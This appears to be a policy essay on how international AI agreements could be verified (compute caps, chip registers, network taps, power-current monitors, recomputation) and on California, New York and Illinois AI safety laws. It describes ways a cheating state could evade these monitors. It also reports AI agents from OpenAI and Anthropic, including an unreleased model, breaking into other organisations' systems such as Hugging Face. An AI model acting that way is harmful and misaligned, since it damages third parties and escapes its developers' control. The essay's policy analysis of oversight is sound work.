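Arms control offers a larger set of cases. For a two-day research event at Uppsala University, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- the number of checking methods;
- how much access inspectors get;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
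- whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused;
- whether countries may monitor each other with satellites and other means of their own;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

The number of methods and the depth of access count most.

| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 59 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 57 |
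| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 49 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 14 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. But danger explains only part of the variation, since biological weapons can kill huge numbers of people, yet their treaty scored 19. Wan and colleagues emphasize politics more. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand intrusive checks because each had something the other wanted to inspect and something to offer in return. Agreements among many countries tended to have weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons.

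The scores are rough because Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves. The scores also measure what an agreement says instead of how well it worked. New START has one of the highest scores, but Russia halted inspections in 2022 and the two countries failed to renew the treaty.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be easier to introduce than deep access to models and training data. But they conclude that verification works best when it prioritises deep access and inspections that are hard to avoid. The measures governments can agree on most easily may therefore leave out much of what makes verification effective.

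Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Their strongest evidence is the contrast between biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without formal inspections. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people, and the outside world learned its extent only from defectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member can request an inspection of a suspected country, which gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse.

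A comparison of five international arrangements concludes that any AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with the field, and ways to protect commercial and state secrets. The agreement should also give countries a reason to join, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI. The comparison warns that inspectors often depend on others for enforcement. Syria, for example, kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia shielded it at the UN Security Council. Five arrangements are too few to show how much each feature contributed, but the Soviet case is hard to dismiss.

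### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

All five main cases are systems that survived, which makes eventual success look more likely than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still had no inspections half a century after it took effect. Experts began studying ways to verify compliance in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. A realistic estimate of how long strong checks take has to include the possibility that they never develop.

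AI also changes faster than aircraft or drugs. If AI regulators took as long as Britain did after Piper Alpha, the models that prompted the reform would have stopped counting as frontier models about six years before every developer had to comply. Most of the estimated benefit in the North Sea came from repairs to three old platforms that would keep operating, but a repair to an AI model may lose its value as soon as the developer replaces the model.

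Rapid growth can overwhelm inspectors too. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, hundreds of new companies applied for safety certificates. The FAA's inspectors and other staff concentrated on these applicants for the next few years, which presumably left less time for existing airlines. The AI Office could have the same problem if many more developers reached the frontier.

However, later systems can copy earlier ones. The founders of the chemical weapons inspectorate modelled it on the IAEA, and it had short-notice inspections from its first day, while the IAEA got its own wider access rights only after 40 years. Legislators are copying AI laws even faster. Illinois adopted most of California's law within a year.

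But copying is not automatic. Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since 1965, but the government only required them offshore 27 years later, in response to a disaster. Institutions are also easier to copy than ways of measuring danger. Von Knebel's *Case Study* explains that nuclear inspectors can work from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. Drug regulators have controlled trials. AI auditors could copy the nuclear agency's structure, but they have no equally settled measure of danger.

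### Checks come quickly when the law requires them

Even allowing for these objections, outside checks arrived within about three years when the law required them, and took decades or never came when it did not. They came quickly under the securities laws, which required audits; the Air Commerce Act, which provided for aircraft certification; and Britain's 1992 regulations, which made operators submit their safety cases for approval. The 1906 drug law required no safety review, so Americans waited until 1938 for one. The Biological Weapons Convention required no inspections, and none were ever introduced.

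This pattern holds whether or not a disaster led to the law, and it includes a system that failed. Faster technology may make the checks worse, but it does not remove the need for a legal right to make them. Strong checks might be quick simply because legislators require them only once they are practical. That was partly true of company accounts, but much less true of the North Sea, where HSE was still working out how to judge the operators' risk calculations after the duties had begun.

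Illinois can therefore expect outside audits soon after its duty begins in 2028, but nobody can sensibly forecast when they would start under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act as they stand. Exactly what a law tells people to check also matters. American auditors examined companies for decades before anyone routinely inspected the auditors, and nuclear inspectors checked declared material for about 20 years without a procedure for finding an entirely secret programme. If Illinois's legislators want auditors to search for undisclosed models, or want someone to check the auditors, they should write that into the law now.

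## How long would it take to verify an agreement between countries?

If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to limit the size of AI training runs, inspectors could probably start counting chips in known data centres within a year. Checking what those chips were doing would take more like five years of well-funded work if either government were determined to cheat. Even then, neither government could completely rule out a hidden site.

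An auditor who visits an AI company can usually rely on outside courts and police, but a state that breaks an agreement controls its own courts, police, borders and power grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. If hiding a training run made it 20% slower, that might deter a company, but probably not a government. They therefore want checks strong enough to make a forbidden training run take over 100 times longer.

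Inspectors would also have a harder task than an auditor in Illinois, who will check whether a company followed its own plan. The inspectors would need to show that a prohibited activity did not happen anywhere in a country. The evidence may include military secrets or the code of the country's best models, which a rival would want to copy. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

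Without verification, each side can cite the other as a reason not to stop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might carry on.

### One rule: no training run above a set size

A cap on training compute is a crude safety rule but one of the easier ones to verify, because computing needs physical chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The example here uses 10²⁶, the size at which California's law starts to apply.

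An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The table shows how long a cheating country would need to reach each cap.

| Cap, in operations | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
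| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A high cap on computing power is much easier to verify than a low one, since a country would have to hide a huge number of chips, or a smaller number for years, to exceed it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a cap that rules out a dangerous model today may allow one in a few years. Governments would probably have to lower the cap, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

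### Counting the chips

Each country would declare its data centres and register the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed between visits. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work. Countries could reduce the inspectors' work by moving their chips to a few large sites, and companies would still own the chips.

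New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can make them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but found the data centres for only 15%. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with inspectors should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. If these were as fast as the H100, a tenth of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, though the missing chips probably have many different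 owners.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and since signals take time to travel, a fast response would prove that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its responses with a secret key, but a government with the key could have another computer respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep a government from extracting the key.

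### Logging what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator has to explain how the chips were used. It would log every job, including the data, settings and saved copies of the model for each training run. The verifier would then add up the chip time used by the jobs it had confirmed and subtract this from the total available. If too little time is left for a forbidden run, the declared chips cannot have done one. This method is called compute accounting.

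A large country's accounts of its chip use would have to be very precise. A million chips provide 90 million chip-days every 90 days, and the forbidden run needs only 2.9 million of them, or 3.2%. The country would therefore have to account for about 97% of its chip time, or more than 99% if a cheat could spread the run over a year.

Honest logs may not be this precise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could do forbidden work and claim it was repetition. The verifier therefore needs evidence that does not come from the operator, such as data from network taps or electrical sensors.

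A network tap is a device that reads the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The system would work as follows:

1. The device turns each message into a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the message.
2. The verifier keeps the hashes, which reveal nothing about the content, and the operator keeps the messages.
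3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the original messages, which the operator sends to a secure facility.
4. If the operator has changed a message, its hash no longer matches.

The device would also change the timing of messages and overwrite the spare fields in their headers, because an operator could hide information in either. Both sides could monitor the hashes through a passive splitter in the optical cable, so neither would have to trust a computer the other had built.

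Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstrator in a few months. Their taps would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but would not directly detect the work. A country that trained a forbidden model and used it inside the same building might send out very little data. Taps on the cables between chips could help with this, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that engineers could fit taps at several levels of an existing data centre's network.

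Electrical sensors can help verify what a chip is doing because different kinds of computing draw current in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests. He fitted a statistical model to flag any other pattern, then hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work. The model detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

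This is a good result, and the monitor had never seen an example of hidden training. But Kimpson used one chip and a small AI model, and did not test the monitor against a cheat who had studied it and adapted. False alarms could also become a problem at large sites. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm.

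The monitor can also fail without anybody noticing if the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is recording the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second recordings of permitted work, about 28 minutes in total. When he added 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half, the monitor no longer detected one of the disguises at all. It still recognised undisguised training almost every time, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test.

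Measuring how much computing a chip has done is even harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, and that even adding recomputation and other restrictions could not rule out hidden work worth about 6% of a machine's capacity. The country with a million chips needs only 3.2% of its chip time for the forbidden run.

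### Recomputing a sample

The most direct way to check a log is to repeat some of the work. For a training run, the verifier would take one saved copy of the model, repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and settings, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The verifier would only have to repeat short stretches, so it could check a large data centre with a much smaller one.

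Both countries would have to trust the smaller data centre. The operator would have to trust that it will not leak the model, and the verifier that it will report mismatches accurately. Harack and colleagues include such a facility in one of their schemes for data centres, and the UN board suggests that the parties could build and guard it jointly.

Suppose 1% of the jobs in the log are false and the verifier recomputes 300 at random. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This gives the verifier about a 95% chance of catching at least one false job. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million jobs as for 100,000.

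| Share of jobs that are false | Chance of catching at least one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the operator cannot change the log after learning which jobs the verifier has chosen, which is one reason to store hashes in advance. Recomputation must also identify every false job. If it identifies only half of them, a false share of 1% is equivalent to one of 0.5%, and the chance of detection falls to 78%.

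AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so a verifier rerunning a job has to tolerate small differences. A cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance, but if it is too strict, honest operators will fail. If one honest job in 1,000 fails to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, so a mismatch should lead to a closer inspection before anyone calls it a violation.

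The calculation also treats all jobs as equally important. A country might log 10,000 jobs and disguise the whole forbidden run as one of them. A random sample of 300 jobs would then have only a 3% chance of including it. The verifier can fix this by choosing random moments on random chips and recomputing whatever was running. The forbidden run takes up 3.2% of the country's chip time over 90 days, so 300 such checks would almost certainly find it. If the country spread the run over a year, 300 checks across that year would have about a 91% chance of finding it.

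Above all, the log has to cover every chip. If a country does its forbidden training on chips it never declared, the verifier could recompute every job in the log and find nothing wrong. The 95% chance of detection applies only to a country that lies about its declared chips.

### Making forbidden training impractical

Some methods would restrict what the chips can do, so the verifier has less to check. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips is enough to run a model that answers users' questions. An agreement could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. The pods could still send and receive text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

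Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon. Inspectors could confirm the limits by examining the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without seeing any code. The option also avoids much of the accounting problem, because the verifier doesn't need to know everything a pod did.

The main risk is that developers learn to train models over slower links. Researchers are already working on this, mostly for commercial reasons, since it lets companies combine several data centres. The limits could also make legitimate work with images and video impractical, so companies would probably object.

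A tamper-resistant security module is more ambitious. In one design, engineers would put a small secure computer next to each AI chip and seal both inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. The secure computer could record what the chip does, control which other chips it communicates with, or shut the chip down when a licence expires. A well-made module would let a verifier check chips without knowing exactly where they are.

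Each government would have to believe that the other had not built a secret weakness into the module. Governments might also worry about who controls the licences, since a device that can switch off a country's AI chips would be an attractive target for an enemy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that several parties approve any action of this kind.

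### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

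Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examined satellite images of known data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

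These estimates assume that nobody is hiding sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A hidden site in that range could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations in one to ten months.

Inspectors would therefore want other sources of information. Anyone who helps build, power or run a secret data centre might talk. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview researchers and keep track of where the leading experts work. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened they are. It might work badly in a country that punishes whistleblowers' families.

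Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. This seems right for new chips, because a secret site has to get them from somewhere. It doesn't help much with chips that a country hid before it signed.

### How ready are the methods?

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except for network taps, where the estimate comes from Cankaya and colleagues.

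| Method | Time needed to develop it | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | High |
| Logs of chip use | Under 1 year | High |
| Limits on data links | Under 1 year | High |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Under 2 years | High |
| Matching power use to permitted work | Under 2 years | High |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | High |
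| Network taps | A few months for a demonstrator | Not rated |
| Recomputing a sample | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Tamper-resistant security modules | 2–5 years | Medium |

These times run from when somebody starts serious work on a method, so the two years since 2024 do not automatically count. They also leave out most of the time governments would need to negotiate and install everything. For example, Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of security module for existing chips in under two years. Elsewhere they allow about a year to mass-produce and fit it, which makes about three years in total.

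Other published estimates are broadly similar. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could do so "within a few years" of serious effort. Their summary table uses five years as its cutoff. Their conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

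Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification but do not say when they would be ready. Three are technical (security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors attached to the hardware) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Baker and colleagues think that the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a country could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. Ideally, a country would have to defeat all six layers to cheat, so each could be imperfect.

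The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts agreed much less about building verification into the hardware. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

The similar estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the same people produced them. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage are among Harack's co-authors, and Brundage also worked on Baker's paper. Scher, Brundage, Baker and Harack all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN board's brief. They may be the best-informed people on the subject, but they have read one another's work and mostly want verification to succeed.

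### What the 2026 pilots can settle

Engineers have started to build some of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a summer 2026 paper from the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

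Both projects were still under way when Amodo described them, and both companies have an interest in presenting verification as achievable. Lucid's arrangement is particularly useful because the designers of a method tend to test it against tricks they have already thought of. If the attackers keep defeating the method, governments will at least learn this before they rely on it in a treaty.

Kimpson's experiment used a chip that Amodo hosts, but it was separate from the recomputation pilot. It makes the estimate of under two years for matching power use look reasonable for a working prototype, though Kimpson did not have to deal with thousands of chips or a hostile government. A successful pilot on one rack would show that recomputation works, but not that two rival governments would trust the same data centre to do it. Neither the experiment nor the pilot addresses undeclared sites.

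If the American and Chinese governments began funding this work in 2027, they could plausibly have inspections, chip registers and limits on data links by 2028 or 2029. Recomputation and security modules that both sides trusted might follow between 2030 and 2032. These dates assume that funding is steady and that each country gives the other access to its data centres, which is much less likely. It took nuclear inspectors decades to get wider access even after countries had accepted inspection in principle.

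Governments could still make a useful agreement before the better technology exists. They could start with a high cap, which is easier to check, and shut down any chips whose use they could not verify. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, because an inspector who can read the code and stand next to the machines doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. This would be expensive and intrusive, so governments would probably accept it only if they were badly frightened.

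### The talks so far

The United States and China are discussing AI measures far more limited than a cap. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries planned another exchange by November.

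Countries could sensibly start with a channel for reporting AI incidents, because it needs hardly any verification. If one country warns its rival about an escaped AI agent, the rival can usually check the warning on its own networks. The two governments could use the same talks to agree on smaller technical steps, such as jointly testing a network tap, without first agreeing on any limit.

Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report from November that the European Union has renewed its push for a global AI pact, after failing to win over Trump. European officials hope the midterm results will help, since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through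 the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Congress can fund research into verification and hold hearings, but only the president can negotiate a treaty with China, and the Senate would need a two-thirds majority to approve it. The EU's best opportunity before the next presidential election may therefore be to get the research funded.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The open letter to EU leaders that called for full enforcement of the AI Act also asks them to support the board. The board could give inspectors a permanent organisation and a budget, but it would have little to inspect until its members agreed on a rule and opened their data centres.

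The same letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their use of computing power. The EU could start without a treaty, because the AI Office can already demand information from developers that sell their models in Europe. If the Office tried compute accounting and recomputation with a few companies, it would learn how often an honest company's logs show a mismatch and how many alarms a real data centre produces. Governments need both figures before they can decide what counts as evidence that another country has cheated.

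## Do weak first laws grow stronger?

American states have so far strengthened AI safety law by passing new laws rather than by strengthening old ones. Illinois copied most of California's SB 53 just over nine months after California's governor signed it, and added a yearly outside audit. California has since passed two laws on auditors. But SB 53 requires no more of developers than it did in 2025, and New York weakened its own law before it took effect. The most ambitious proposals, which would let California set safety standards and shut down dangerous models, are still only recommendations.

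### From a veto back to similar ideas

California nearly began with a much stronger law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency, and face clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Several of the largest developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

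Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by their size rather than by how dangerous they were (Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). He then set up the expert group behind the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. SB 53 followed in 2025 as a compromise that made companies disclose their safety plans but let them decide what the plans contained. It only partly met Newsom's objection because, like SB 1047, it selects models by training compute, although most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue.

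In September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and a kill switch. Both ideas had been in the bill he vetoed.

Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly say that the veto delayed California by at least two years. If Newsom had signed the bill, auditors might have been examining OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But other states might not have copied a stronger law, and New York's experience gives this some support. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed as similar in substance to SB 1047, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. The final law cut those penalties to a tenth and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A mild law has spread quickly, while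 the two stronger bills were vetoed or weakened once they reached a governor.

### What California's experts recommend

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency had prepared with outside experts. The table compares its main recommendations with California's current law.

| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Recommendation |
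|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside testing | Optional | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, and report more kinds of incident |
| Dangerous models | No power to stop them | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that builds AI | No limit | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |
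| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on critical risks | Protection for contractors and former employees too |

Testing during training would fill an important gap. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, so a test just before release would have come too late.

According to UA.News, officials could use the shutdown power only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

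These limits are sensible, but officials need a way to get the evidence. If they first learned about a dangerous model from the newspapers, they would usually be too late to stop it. The shutdown power is therefore much less useful without the outside testing and the wider incident reporting.

The limit on AI that builds AI would probably be the hardest part to turn into law. It targets recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's statement, printed by Random Lengths News, describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers already use AI to write code, so legislators would have to decide where ordinary assistance ends. The disclosure requirement looks more practical. If developers reported how much computing power they used to automate AI research, the state could watch the trend for a year or two before choosing a cap.

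None of the recommendations is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. That promise covers two of the recommendations but not state-set standards or a cap on self-improvement, which companies may resist more. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation, among other things, but that statement does not endorse every recommendation.

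California is also testing what its existing laws can do. That same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had been investigating the Hugging Face attack, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models even if the legislature does nothing. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years.

### Where did the evidence for stricter rules come from?

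Ziosi and her co-authors theorize that a disclosure law such as SB 53 produces the evidence and expertise for stricter rules later. They do not claim that SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

The events of 2026 support this theory only in part. California moved towards stricter rules because of break-ins that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. Legislators learned about them from a victim, from the companies' voluntary announcements and from the press. SB 53 did help indirectly, because its failure was public. When the state's emergency office told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, it became clear which clause needed changing. But a law's failures can prompt changes in this way only if someone outside the reporting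 system discloses the incidents.

The law may have done more to build expertise. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, now works for California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports. But Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's expert group in 2025 and worked on the Carnegie report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. Several of the people who favoured a gradual approach now work for companies that benefit from one, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

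Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, doubts that disclosure alone protects anyone. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it points out that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. If it had promised more, it could withdraw the promise by publishing a revised framework.

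ARI is right about the text of the law. The risk of embarrassment probably does help, as a defender of SB 53 could argue, because customers, employees and journalists will read the frameworks companies publish. But the median score of 18% in SaferAI's grading suggests that companies can promise quite little without much embarrassment.

Ziosi's group and ARI also disagree less than they seem to. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency and mainly objects to using it as a national standard. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a weak law, but Congress may take years to update one even when most members agree on the change. If so, a weak first law is a reasonable bet for California, but a poor one for Congress unless it also lets an agency update the rules.

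### Do early laws lock in mistakes?

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, writes that California's laws become outdated almost immediately. He was writing about SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations, and would prefer rules from people willing to be wrong and change course. His complaint doesn't fit SB 813 well, because the law sets up a system for approving verifiers without locking in the tests they use.

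The definition of a critical safety incident is a much better example. It failed its first serious test less than seven months after SB 53 took effect. By then, New York and Illinois had copied it. Illinois's governor had signed his state's version five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Three legislatures now have to correct the same mistake, and the companies can lobby against the correction in each state.

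Salib answers this kind of criticism by arguing that an imperfect law is still better than the likely alternative. In June 2025, he replied to critics of New York's bill who complained that its terms were vague, the attorney general had too few staff, there might not be enough auditors, and the fines could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib accepted most of these points but argued that the same objections would count against any law, since every law has some vague terms and every regulator has limited staff. He said critics needed to explain what a better law would look like and why anyone would pass it.

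He also expected that Congress would not act soon, and that states might copy one another instead of writing incompatible rules. Both predictions have held for 18 months. The copying partly addresses a common business complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since a developer can use the same documents to meet most of the requirements in California, New York and Illinois.

His argument is weaker if a mild law makes a strong one harder to pass by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. There is little sign of this with SB 53 so far. But the break-ins put AI back on the agenda within a year, and without them legislators might have moved on to other issues, as Congress did for decades after its first drug law.

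### Should governments build capacity before they write rules?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide how strictly to do it. Skilled staff, secure ways to receive information and the ability to test models would be useful whether AI turned out to be very dangerous or fairly safe. These take years to build, so a government that waits until the risks are obvious may have nobody who can respond. Winter and Bullock think preparing would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on AI companies.

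Fist, Khan and colleagues also put transparency and government expertise near the top of their list in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They worry that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies, and that rules could put the more careful developers at a disadvantage. They also want governments to prepare now because a frightened public might otherwise demand something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

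This is a stronger argument for hiring people early than for putting off binding rules, because a government can neglect its own experts when no law requires it to use them. The American testing centre, CAISI, is an example. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings.

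A government may also end up using its power without published rules. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), Ball argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system. By his account, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and appeared to have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, apparently including the officials who gave it.

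Ball expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. But he was right that officials who face a dangerous model will probably act whether or not they have rules, and that developers and the public would both be better off if the rules came first.

In practice, the capacity-first position is also close to Ziosi's. Winter and Bullock support reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and definitions that regulators can update quickly. All of these need a law, and SB 53 already contains the first two in some form. New York went further by making developers pay for the office that oversees them, which protects the office's budget better than a yearly vote would.

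### Are ordinary laws enough?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks debates about AI focus too much on what the rules should be and too little on who produces and applies them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that normal legal methods alone will not control AI that transforms the economy. An official who doubts a carmaker's claims can buy the car and take it apart, but the most advanced AI models stay inside private companies, and even their developers don't fully understand how they work.

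Her first remedy is a national register of frontier models. Before offering a model in a country, a developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and would not require the model to meet any standard. But businesses could buy only registered models, and would face penalties if they did not check that a model was registered. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of similar models, and their customers would have to stop using them.

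New York and Illinois have adopted a limited version of this idea. They register developers, along with their owners and contact people, while Hadfield would register each model and what it can do. Her version would give officials far more information, and the threat of losing every business customer would probably worry a large developer more than a $1 million fine. But that threat doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so Hadfield's register would not have given anyone a way to switch off the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

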